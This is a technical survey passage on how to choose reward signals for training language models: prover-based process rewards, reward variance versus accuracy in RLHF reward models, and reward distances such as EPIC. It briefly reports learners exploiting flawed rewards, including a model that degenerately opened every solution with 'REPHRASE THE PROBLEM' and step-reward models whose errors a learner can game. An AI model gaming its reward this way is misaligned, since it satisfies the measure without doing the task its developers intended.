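A language model working through a maths problem is in much the same position as the learner in a long corridor, because it may write ten lines of reasoning and only the final answer shows whether they were any good. An outcome reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A step-level reward, usually called a process reward, scores each line separately.

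Here a state is the problem plus the steps written so far, an action is the next step, and the outcome reward is the true reward. Writing a step adds it to the text, so transitions are deterministic. Rewards are not discounted, so $V^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ gets from $s$ to a correct answer.

Early step-level rewards measured whether each step was correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a reward model trained on step labels was better at picking the best of 500 answers than one trained on outcome labels. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers instead trained models on automatically labelled step rewards with reinforcement learning, they gained only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. The paper attributes the small gain to rewarding correctness, and argues that a step reward should measure progress instead.

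### Progress under a prover

To measure progress, Setlur and colleagues use a second policy, the prover $\mu$, which tries to finish the solution from wherever the learner has got to. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the prover's chance of success:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s) = V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text after the step. This is the prover's advantage. Unlike the target policy in the earlier criteria, the prover need not be a policy that the learner should approach.

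The learner still receives the outcome reward. In the policy gradient, each step gets the weight

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \beta A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prover's contribution. A step that helps the prover can therefore earn credit even if the learner's answer turns out to be wrong. If the prover is the learner itself, the extra term only makes the usual update $1+\beta$ times as long. Choosing a different prover means choosing a different candidate reward.

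The equation above is also potential-based shaping, with the prover's value as the potential. The advantages over a whole answer sum to the outcome minus $V^\mu$ at the start. The choice of prover therefore matters only because the method credits each step with its own prover advantage and no later ones, which corresponds to $h=1$ for this part of the reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. The theorem concerns the end point of learning. A policy that maximises the sum of a prover's advantages also maximises the true reward, even if the prover is very poor at the task, so the theorem cannot help a designer choose the prover that speeds up learning the most.

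Jia and colleagues also prove that using action values $Q^\mu$ instead of advantages can lead to a suboptimal policy. Setlur and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded steps with $Q^\mu$. The learner began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there. A strong prover can solve the problem with or without this step, so the step's action value is high but its advantage is close to zero.

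### The bound on policy improvement

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) print a lower bound on the gain from one update in the conference version of *Rewarding Progress*. The learner has a tabular softmax policy and takes a small natural-gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the combined reward, with $\beta = 1$:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\exp\Big(\alpha\big(A^\pi(s,a) + A^\mu(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

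For a distribution $\rho$ over states and some positive constant $C$, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[V^{\pi'}(s) - V^\pi(s)\big] \;\ge\; C\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big)}_{\text{distinguishability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)A^\pi(s,a)\big]}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

Distinguishability is the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the learner writes. It is large when the prover's chance of success depends heavily on which step the learner chose. Alignment averages a product of two advantages, as does the 2024 criterion of Devidze and colleagues. It is positive when the steps that help the prover also tend to help the learner.

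Together the terms form a surrogate score for a prover, because they can be computed from completions by the learner and the prover without updating either. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its advantages distinguish the learner's steps well without ranking them too differently from the learner's own advantages.

### An error in the proof

The proof does not establish the distinguishability term. It correctly derives that the gain is at least the *fall* in the average prover advantage of the learner's steps, but the next line replaces the fall with a rise. With that sign corrected, the inequality is true but usually gives only a negative lower bound on the gain. The final line also has a minus sign before the alignment term, where the theorem has a plus.

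The first-order gain is easy to work out directly. The update changes the probability of each step by about

$$\alpha\,\pi(a \mid s)\Big(A^\pi(s,a) + A^\mu(s,a) - \mathbb E_{b\sim\pi}[A^\mu(s,b)]\Big).$$

Multiplying by the learner's own advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ and summing over the steps gives the gain from the changed choice in state $s$:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\pi(s,a)\big) + \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

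The variance here is the learner's, and the outcome reward alone would produce the same term. The prover contributes only through alignment.

The prover's variance still matters, because alignment equals the correlation between the prover's and the learner's advantages times both standard deviations. If the prover's advantage is the same for every step, alignment is zero. A large variance helps the next update only if the two sets of advantages are positively correlated, and the benefit grows in proportion to the prover's standard deviation rather than its variance.

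### Two steps and three provers

Suppose that at some point in a solution, a learner writes one of two next steps, each half the time. Step 1 is sound and step 2 contains an error. The learner finishes correctly 60% of the time after step 1 and, because it often corrects its errors, 50% of the time after step 2. The table compares three possible provers. Gains are to first order, per unit of update step size, and count only the effect of changing the probabilities of these two steps.

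| Prover | Success after step 1 | Success after step 2 | Distinguishability | Alignment | Learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |
| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |

The outcome reward alone gives a gain of 0.0025. The very weak prover adds little because it fails after either step, and the very strong one adds little because it succeeds after either. The middling prover quadruples the gain, although it is worse than the learner from both positions. It rarely recovers from the mistake in step 2, so its failures are clear evidence of that mistake.

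Suppose another prover has the middling prover's success rates reversed, with 0.10 after step 1 and 0.40 after step 2. This could happen if step 1 sets up a method that the learner knows but the prover doesn't. Distinguishability is still 0.0225 and alignment is −0.0075, so the two terms of the printed bound sum to +0.0150, but the learner's actual gain from this choice is −0.0050. The full theorem also updates every later step, which could offset this loss, but a designer who ranked provers by the printed sum would put this one far above the very strong prover.

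If the advantages were known exactly, multiplying the very strong prover's advantages by 15 would produce the same update as using the middling prover's. In practice, a designer has to estimate each prover's success rates from repeated attempts. With 20 completions after each step, the very strong prover's gap of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap itself. The middling prover's gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.13. Measuring the very strong prover's gap with the same relative precision would take about 530 completions after each step.

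### Provers made from the learner

A simple way to get a prover is to let the learner try $K$ times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose the learner's success rate is 0.20 after one possible step and 0.10 after another. Best-of-4 raises these rates to 0.59 and 0.34, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.25. With best-of-32 the rates are 0.999 and 0.97, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

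Setlur and colleagues calculate that when a learner's success rates are small compared with $1/K$, such a prover multiplies distinguishability by about $K^2$ and changes alignment by a factor of at most about $K$. They conclude that the improvement grows with $K^2$, but under the corrected formula, the prover's contribution to the next update grows only with $K$.

The main benefit may be faster learning over many updates, which neither version of the formula measures because both bound the gain from a single update. If the learner almost never finishes correctly after either step, its own advantages are close to zero, and so is the gain from the next update, whichever prover the designer picks. But rewards from a prover that succeeds more often after step 1 can train the learner to write step 1, which helps once the learner gets better at finishing.

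### Experiments with a hidden sequence and with Gemma models

In a toy task, Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to write ten tokens that contain a hidden five-token sequence, with no reward for partial matches. They could estimate the advantages almost exactly because they used more than 100 completions for each estimate. With a suitable prover, the learner reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. A parameter set the prover's strength, and values between 8 and 15 helped a learner that started at 5. Outside this range, the prover's advantages were close to zero in most states.

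The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The researchers trained a separate model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's success rate from each partial solution. They then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, comparing the combined reward with the reward from an outcome reward model alone.

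The 2B learner reached about 26% accuracy, 7 points higher than with the outcome reward, and matched the outcome-trained model's accuracy in a sixth of the iterations. The 9B learner reached about 56%, a gain of 6 points, and was five times as fast. For each model, three runs with different seeds agreed to within 0.3 points, which rules out a lucky training run with the combined reward. But the test set has only 500 problems, so an accuracy near 56% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

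The models trained with a prover also explored better, solving more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained 2B model was less likely to find a correct answer than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues suggest that its answers had become too similar to one another.

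### Do the two terms predict the best prover?

These results are good evidence that a prover's advantages can speed up learning and improve the policy reached within the training budget. The evidence that the two terms, distinguishability and alignment, predict *which* prover helps most is much weaker. Setlur and colleagues say that the right-hand side of their bound is easy to compute, but they report neither term for any of the Gemma provers.

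In reinforcement learning, they compared two provers, the original fine-tuned 2B and 9B models. The 2B prover worked better for both learners. It was weaker than the 9B learner from the start, and both provers became weaker than the learners within a few updates, which directly supports the claim that a weaker prover can help. The comparison does not show that the 2B prover worked better because its advantages varied more.

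The search experiments test more provers. In these experiments, the model's parameters stay fixed and the step scores decide which partial solutions to continue. For the 2B model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. With provers based on the three model sizes, the 9B prover was best for the 2B and 27B models, and the 27B prover was best for the 9B model. A prover of intermediate strength is often best, as the theory suggests. However, a prover's success in search does not reliably predict its value in training, since the best prover for the 2B model was the 9B one in search and the 2B one in reinforcement learning.

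Setlur and colleagues also tried to make the strong prover useful by giving it less credit for longer solutions, so that a useful step from the learner would earn the prover more credit by shortening the rest of the solution. The 2B learner still did worse with this 9B prover than with the plain 2B prover. They suggest that a strong prover ignores the learner's work and starts its own solution, which takes about the same number of steps whatever the learner has done. This explanation is plausible, but they would have had to measure the advantages to test it.

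As with the 2024 criterion, nobody seems to have published a ranking test, which here would compare a range of provers. Such a test would have to tune $\beta$ separately for each prover, so that a prover does not rank higher just because its larger advantages produce larger updates.

### The price of repeated completions

Scoring a prover avoids training the learner, but training the verifier takes a lot of computation. For each base model, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and used 20 completions of each to estimate its success rate, or about six million completions in total. The data set was roughly ten times as large as an outcome reward model's because each solution has about ten steps.

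They calculate that reinforcement learning on the 2B model took $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations with the prover, compared with $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ for the same performance with the outcome reward. These figures exclude the computation used to prepare the verifier. As a rough estimate, if each of the six million completions has 100 tokens and the prover has two billion parameters, generating them takes another $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which cancels most of the reduction even before the verifier is trained. The preparation adds less computation per run if several training runs share one verifier.

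*Stop Summation* (2025) also says that generating repeated completions for step-level rewards takes significant computation. It adds that dense rewards work well in games and robotics but have had limited success in improving advanced reasoning in language models.

### Outcome rewards as the competitor

Since 2024, outcome rewards have become a stronger competitor to step-level rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as trained only on outcome rewards. R1 shows that a model can learn to reason well without step-level rewards, but they might still have sped up its training.

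Jia and colleagues give a theoretical argument for outcome rewards. They take a fixed set of solutions with only a total reward for each, and fit a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals. The error in the estimated return of a policy is then at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the policy visits. It can be exponentially smaller than the corresponding coefficient for whole solutions, which earlier theory suggested was necessary.

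They conclude that outcome data are statistically no worse than step-level data, up to a factor polynomial in $H$, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. This is compatible with the results for provers, because a sixfold speed-up for ten-step solutions is well within a polynomial factor, and a reward that compensates for a real algorithm's weaknesses is still useful.

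The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out two weaknesses: every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the learner gets no useful signal when all the answers in a group are wrong. A prover that sometimes succeeds could still tell the steps apart in such a group.

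### Doubts about step-level rewards

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wide range of step-level rewards all failed to provide a useful signal across three model sizes and two data sets. The rewards came from a language model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of the listed designs used a prover's advantages, so the result casts doubt on step-level rewards in general but does not contradict Setlur and colleagues.

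The learner may also exploit errors in the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models that score steps can be biased and badly calibrated, while a reliable check of the final answer is hard to exploit. Shaping does not prevent this problem, because these step rewards preserve the right optimum only if the potential at the end matches the true outcome up to a constant. A verifier that gives high values to wrong final answers violates that condition.

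*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general invariance constraint for step-level rewards, which requires that the actions with the highest *cumulative* step reward also be the best for the final outcome.

Some newer methods restrict what a step-level reward can do. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) uses step scores only to redistribute the GRPO advantage among the turns of an attempt. The weights are positive and average 1, so every turn keeps the sign of the outcome advantage. This limits the damage from a bad step score but gives up the benefit Setlur and colleagues consider most important. A good step in a failed attempt cannot earn positive credit, and when every attempt in a group fails, there is no advantage to redistribute.

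*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses progress measured by a prover, but for longer reasoning, where a model makes several attempts before it answers. It adds a reward for the progress made by each attempt instead of each step, so it needs estimates at fewer points. The prover can be the learner itself, made to stop thinking and give its best answer. This prover has the same parameters as the learner but behaves differently because it can't reason any further, so its advantages can add information that the learner's own advantages lack.

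## Reward variance and accuracy in language-model training

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but not whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. For tasks that need such judgements, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model is the candidate reward, and the true reward is whatever the people's judgements express. Many reward models are publicly available, and developers choose among them with a surrogate score.

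### Accuracy on pairs of answers

The usual score is accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, a true reward $R$ and a reward model $\hat R$, the model is right about the pair if

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat R(x,y)-\hat R(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big).$$

Accuracy is popular because it requires only a label showing which answer is better, not the value of the true reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures a harder version of accuracy on 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

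Accuracy fails to account for the learner in two ways. The benchmark's answers come from a range of other language models, whereas in training the reward model scores only the learner's own answers. A correct ranking also counts the same toward accuracy whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 1, but a policy-gradient update depends on the size of that difference.

### Why close scores give a small gradient

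*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues, proposes a second quantity, the reward variance. It is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the learner's current policy $\pi$ gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat R(x,y)-\hat R(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side shows what it measures, which is how far apart the scores of two typical answers are. (The previous section's distinguishability is the same kind of quantity for a prover's advantages.)

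For a single prompt and a tabular softmax policy with one parameter for each complete answer, reward variance limits the length of the gradient. As in the derivation of the one-step score, each entry of the gradient is an answer's probability times its advantage, $\pi(y)\big(\hat R(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]\big)$. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squares of these entries. Since $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$, this sum is at most the reward variance, so the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the reward.

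Under small updates, the expected true reward changes at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(R(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[R]\big)\big(\hat R(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]\big).$$

This is the 2024 one-step score of Devidze and colleagues, applied to a task with a single action. It can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of $R$ and $\hat R$. So if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the learner's likely answers, the learner's true reward can hardly change, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly.

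Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the parameters stay close to their starting values for a long time. The gradient is small at the start, and it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small.

### What the theorems assume

Their first theorem covers any language model that picks each token with a softmax. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time until the expected value of *any* reward function, including the true one, has risen by a given amount is then at least of the order

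$$\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and the average runs over the training prompts. The result holds with or without the usual penalty for moving too far from the initial policy.

The bound is a weak predictor of training time. Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in variance raises it only tenfold. It also contains a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, where $L$ is the maximum answer length. This factor is about one two-millionth at the 512-token limit used in the paper's experiments. Since the bound is a lower bound, it doesn't imply that high variance will make learning fast.

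The second theorem compares two reward models for a tabular policy. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it takes time of order $1/\pi_0(y^+)$, where $y^+$ is some good answer. In the proof, the accurate model's scores all lie in a tiny interval, while the inaccurate model gives $y^+$ a high score and reverses the true ranking of the remaining answers. A more general version allows almost any pair of accuracies. The theorem shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast improvement, but not how often real reward models resemble either construction.

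According to the third theorem, which of two reward models is better can depend on the learner. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both good answers, but one reward model gives a high score only to $y_1$ and the other only to $y_2$. A learner that almost never writes $y_2$ gets nearly the same score for everything under the second model, so it learns quickly only from the first. A learner that almost never writes $y_1$ learns quickly only from the second.

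### A perfectly accurate but slow teacher

The following calculation is not from the paper. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the learner starts by choosing each a third of the time. It trains with exact gradients and a step size of 1. The table shows how many updates it takes for the learner's expected true reward to rise from 0 to above 0.5.

| Reward | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Standard deviation of scores | Updates needed |
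|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, 0, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Compressed | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 3 of 3 | 0.0082 | about 250 |
| Misranked | 1, −1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 | 4 |

The misranked reward puts the worst answer above the middling one, but the learner needs only one extra update. Learning with the compressed reward takes about 80 times as long as with the true reward, even though the compressed reward ranks every answer correctly. For tabular policies, the paper proves a sharper bound, which here is $2(1-e^{-0.25})$ divided by the standard deviation. This gives at least 54 updates for the compressed reward and about half an update for the other two.

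Multiplying the compressed scores by 100 would fully correct the problem in this example. The remaining question is whether low variance still matters once reward models share a scale.

### Six reward models for one learner

Razin and colleagues tested this with the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward because repeated human ratings would be too expensive. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts with "on-policy" pairs, in which the initial policy had written both answers, ranged from 100% down to 0% across the five models. A sixth reward was ArmoRM itself with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

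The learner trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The table gives each reward's properties and its rank among the six by gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. The paper does not report these ranks, but only one order fits its rank correlations.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Place by true gain |
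|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Accurate, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the learner's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. In the first passes through the prompts, training on a reward model could raise the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the reward models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

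The evidence for variance over accuracy depends heavily on the sixth, artificial reward. Without it, variance ranks the other five rewards in the same order as accuracy on the learner's own answers does, so the two predict the ranking of the gains equally well, with a correlation of 0.6. Accuracy on other models' answers still predicts it poorly, with a correlation of −0.3. For ordinary reward models, the experiment mainly shows that accuracy should be measured on the learner's own answers.

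### Why variance alone cannot be the score

Reversing the sign of every score changes neither distinguishability nor variance, but the learner then gets worse. A second experiment gives a less extreme example. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models on four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every learner and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. As the third theorem suggests, the best reward model varied from learner to learner and wasn't always the most accurate one.

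Reward variance also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all quadruples it. To compare reward models fairly, the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, and the reward variance is the part of it that lies *within* prompts. ArmoRM's value of 0.256 means that about three quarters of the variation in its scores is between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer. A learner that compares answers to the same prompt cannot use the variation between prompts.

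In another set of runs, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. All the rewards then had the same average variance during training, so the first theorem gave the same bound for each. Yet the variance measured on the original scale still predicted how well training went. This supports using variance as a score, but it also suggests that something other than the overall size of the gradient explains part of the pattern, and accuracy on the learner's own answers is an obvious possibility.

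The learning algorithm can also change the scale. GRPO, in its usual form, divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which would almost completely undo the compression in the sixth reward. The paper's GRPO runs repeat the comparison between learners but not the test with the compressed reward. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, also largely cancels any factor common to all gradients, which may be why multiplying all the rewards by a constant made no difference in preliminary runs. Another explanation, suggested in the paper, is that larger rewards also amplify the noise in the estimated gradients.

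### RewardBench 2 and trained policies

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N selection, which involves no training. A language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet gone through RLHF, on seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

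A high correlation is unsurprising here because picking the best of 16 answers is much like the benchmark's task of picking the best of four, and both depend only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however far apart its scores are.

For the other use, Malik and colleagues trained the same language model on 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, which roughly matched the 60.3 of a model trained directly on preference data without a reward model. The benchmark can therefore help to reject bad reward models, but it is little help in choosing among the decent ones.

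Several of the top reward models fell outside even this loose pattern. The trained policy was much worse when the reward model and the learner came from different lineages, for example Llama Instruct for the reward model and Tulu for the learner. Performance also fell when the two were trained on different sets of prompts. Changing the strength of the penalty for leaving the initial policy did not close the gap between lineages, and other benchmarks did not predict it either. A reward model from another lineage may give the learner's typical answers nearly equal scores, or it may rank them wrongly, but we cannot tell which from the drop in test results.

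The PPO results also come from the best checkpoints across runs with various settings, so they reflect how good a policy each reward model can produce more than how quickly it produces one. Reward variance might still have predicted that speed.

Earlier work had raised similar doubts. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues (2024), tests reward models on correctness and human preferences, and Malik and colleagues credit it with extending such evaluations to RLHF training. Wen and colleagues (2024) asked whether accuracy predicts downstream performance. Razin and colleagues list the Wen study among three in which more accurate reward models did not always lead to better language models. They also cite both Frick and Wen when saying that the relationship between accuracy and performance depends on which reward models are compared. This may be why a benchmark looks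 useful in one study but not in another. Accuracy easily separates terrible reward models from good ones, but developers usually have to choose among good ones.

### Errors that speed up learning

Some ranking errors are harmless, and a few are useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a prompt with one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and many bad ones. If the learner writes the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one, the ordinary policy gradient raises the mediocre answer's parameter faster, even though its advantage is smaller. The learner then settles on the mediocre answer, where the gradient is almost zero.

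The paper's example uses true rewards of 1 for an excellent answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one. The table below assumes a single bad answer and adds starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79, in the same order. It compares the true reward with a reward model that scores the mediocre answer as −1. The step size is 1.

| Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | True gain from a small update, per unit of step size | Updates until the learner picks the excellent answer 90% of the time |
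|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.171 | roughly 10,000 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.004 | about 40 |

The true reward rates better than the flawed one on accuracy, variance and the one-step score. This ranking holds for the next few updates. After eight updates with the true reward, the learner picks the mediocre answer 94% of the time, and its expected true reward has risen from −0.62 to about 0.7. It then takes thousands of updates to find the excellent answer. Learning with the flawed reward starts more slowly, because almost all the learner's answers get the same reward, but the mediocre answer is never rewarded. The true reward is therefore the better choice for a run of ten updates, but the flawed reward is better for a run of a hundred.

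Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. They assume exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the mediocre and excellent answers resemble each other, learning one can help the model learn the other, and the delay may disappear.

A similar effect appeared when a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half points could lead it to learn only that one, whereas the stricter reward taught both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, however, half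 points taught both instructions quickly despite a large initial difference in difficulty, even where the stricter reward failed.

### A test with thirteen reward models

Shang and colleagues use this theory to derive a "harm-aware" accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the worse answer also scores above the learner's average for that prompt. An answer below the average generally loses probability anyway, so overrating it slightly does little damage. Computing the average requires sampling answers from the learner but not updating it.

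They then ran the kind of ranking test that is missing for the criteria in earlier sections. They trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models, three times each, for a total of 156 runs. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. Besides rank correlation they report regret, the percentage of the best achievable gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest score:

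$$\text{regret} = 100\cdot\frac{G_{\text{best}}-G_{\text{chosen}}}{G_{\text{best}}},$$

where $G$ is the rise in true reward from training. Regret is the more practical measure, since a developer only needs one good reward model and doesn't care about the order of the bad ones.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the true gain, and a lower regret, than plain accuracy. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts, consistent with the earlier results on on-policy answers. The pattern was similar with a different data set, a different stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

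The one-step formula weights answers by their squared probability, but weighting each example by the probability of its answers did not help consistently. This is not strong evidence against the formula, because the researchers used the average probability per token, which varies far less between answers than the probability of a whole answer. They used the average to avoid a bias against long answers.

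Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any metric of this kind to work well. The expression for the rate of true improvement supports this, because it multiplies the *amounts* by which $R$ and $\hat R$ differ from their averages. For the natural gradient, it becomes the covariance of the two rewards over the learner's answers, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. A score based on this covariance would account for both the direction of the reward differences, which variance ignores, and their size, which accuracy ignores. But it would need numerical estimates of the true reward, and it would still predict only the next update, as the example with the mediocre answer shows.

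### Predicting the trained policy itself

Even with complete training runs, the ranking of two reward models can depend on the step at which they are compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language-model judges before and after they are trained to judge. With judges that reason before giving a verdict, the policy trained with the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the untrained judge. With judges that give only a verdict, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout. The paper also notes that the most accurate judge need not be the best one for training a policy, although the supporting figure shows fitted curves rather than raw results.

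Checking a surrogate against training takes far more computation than calculating the surrogate. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the reported runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, compared with less than 100 for scoring, sampling and training the reward models.

*PoEM* (2026) predicts the policy that training on a new reward model would produce, rather than reducing the reward model to one number. It does this by combining policies already trained on other reward models. In one test, the new reward model had eight billion parameters, and the five existing policies had been trained on smaller reward models from the same family. The combined policy achieved the whole gain in reward. Two training runs also used the new reward model directly. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combined policy was closer to the policy from the first run than the policy from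 the second run was.

The method depends on having suitable policies to combine. A weighted sum of the five smaller reward models explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores within a prompt, compared with 55% for nine reward models from other groups. This was a favourable case, because all five had been trained on the same preference data as the large one. A developer with a new kind of reward model would have no such related models, so using the method to avoid training one policy would first require training several others.

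## Distances between a candidate reward and the true reward

A designer who can compute the true reward for any transition can compare the candidate with it directly. The obvious measure is correlation, which ignores differences of scale and constant shifts but is affected by potential-based shaping, even though shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself in a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. They converted the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1 and got 0.64, compared with about 0.71 for two unrelated rewards.

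Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the shaping before computing the correlation. They developed it to evaluate rewards learned from human data.

### Removing the shaping

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

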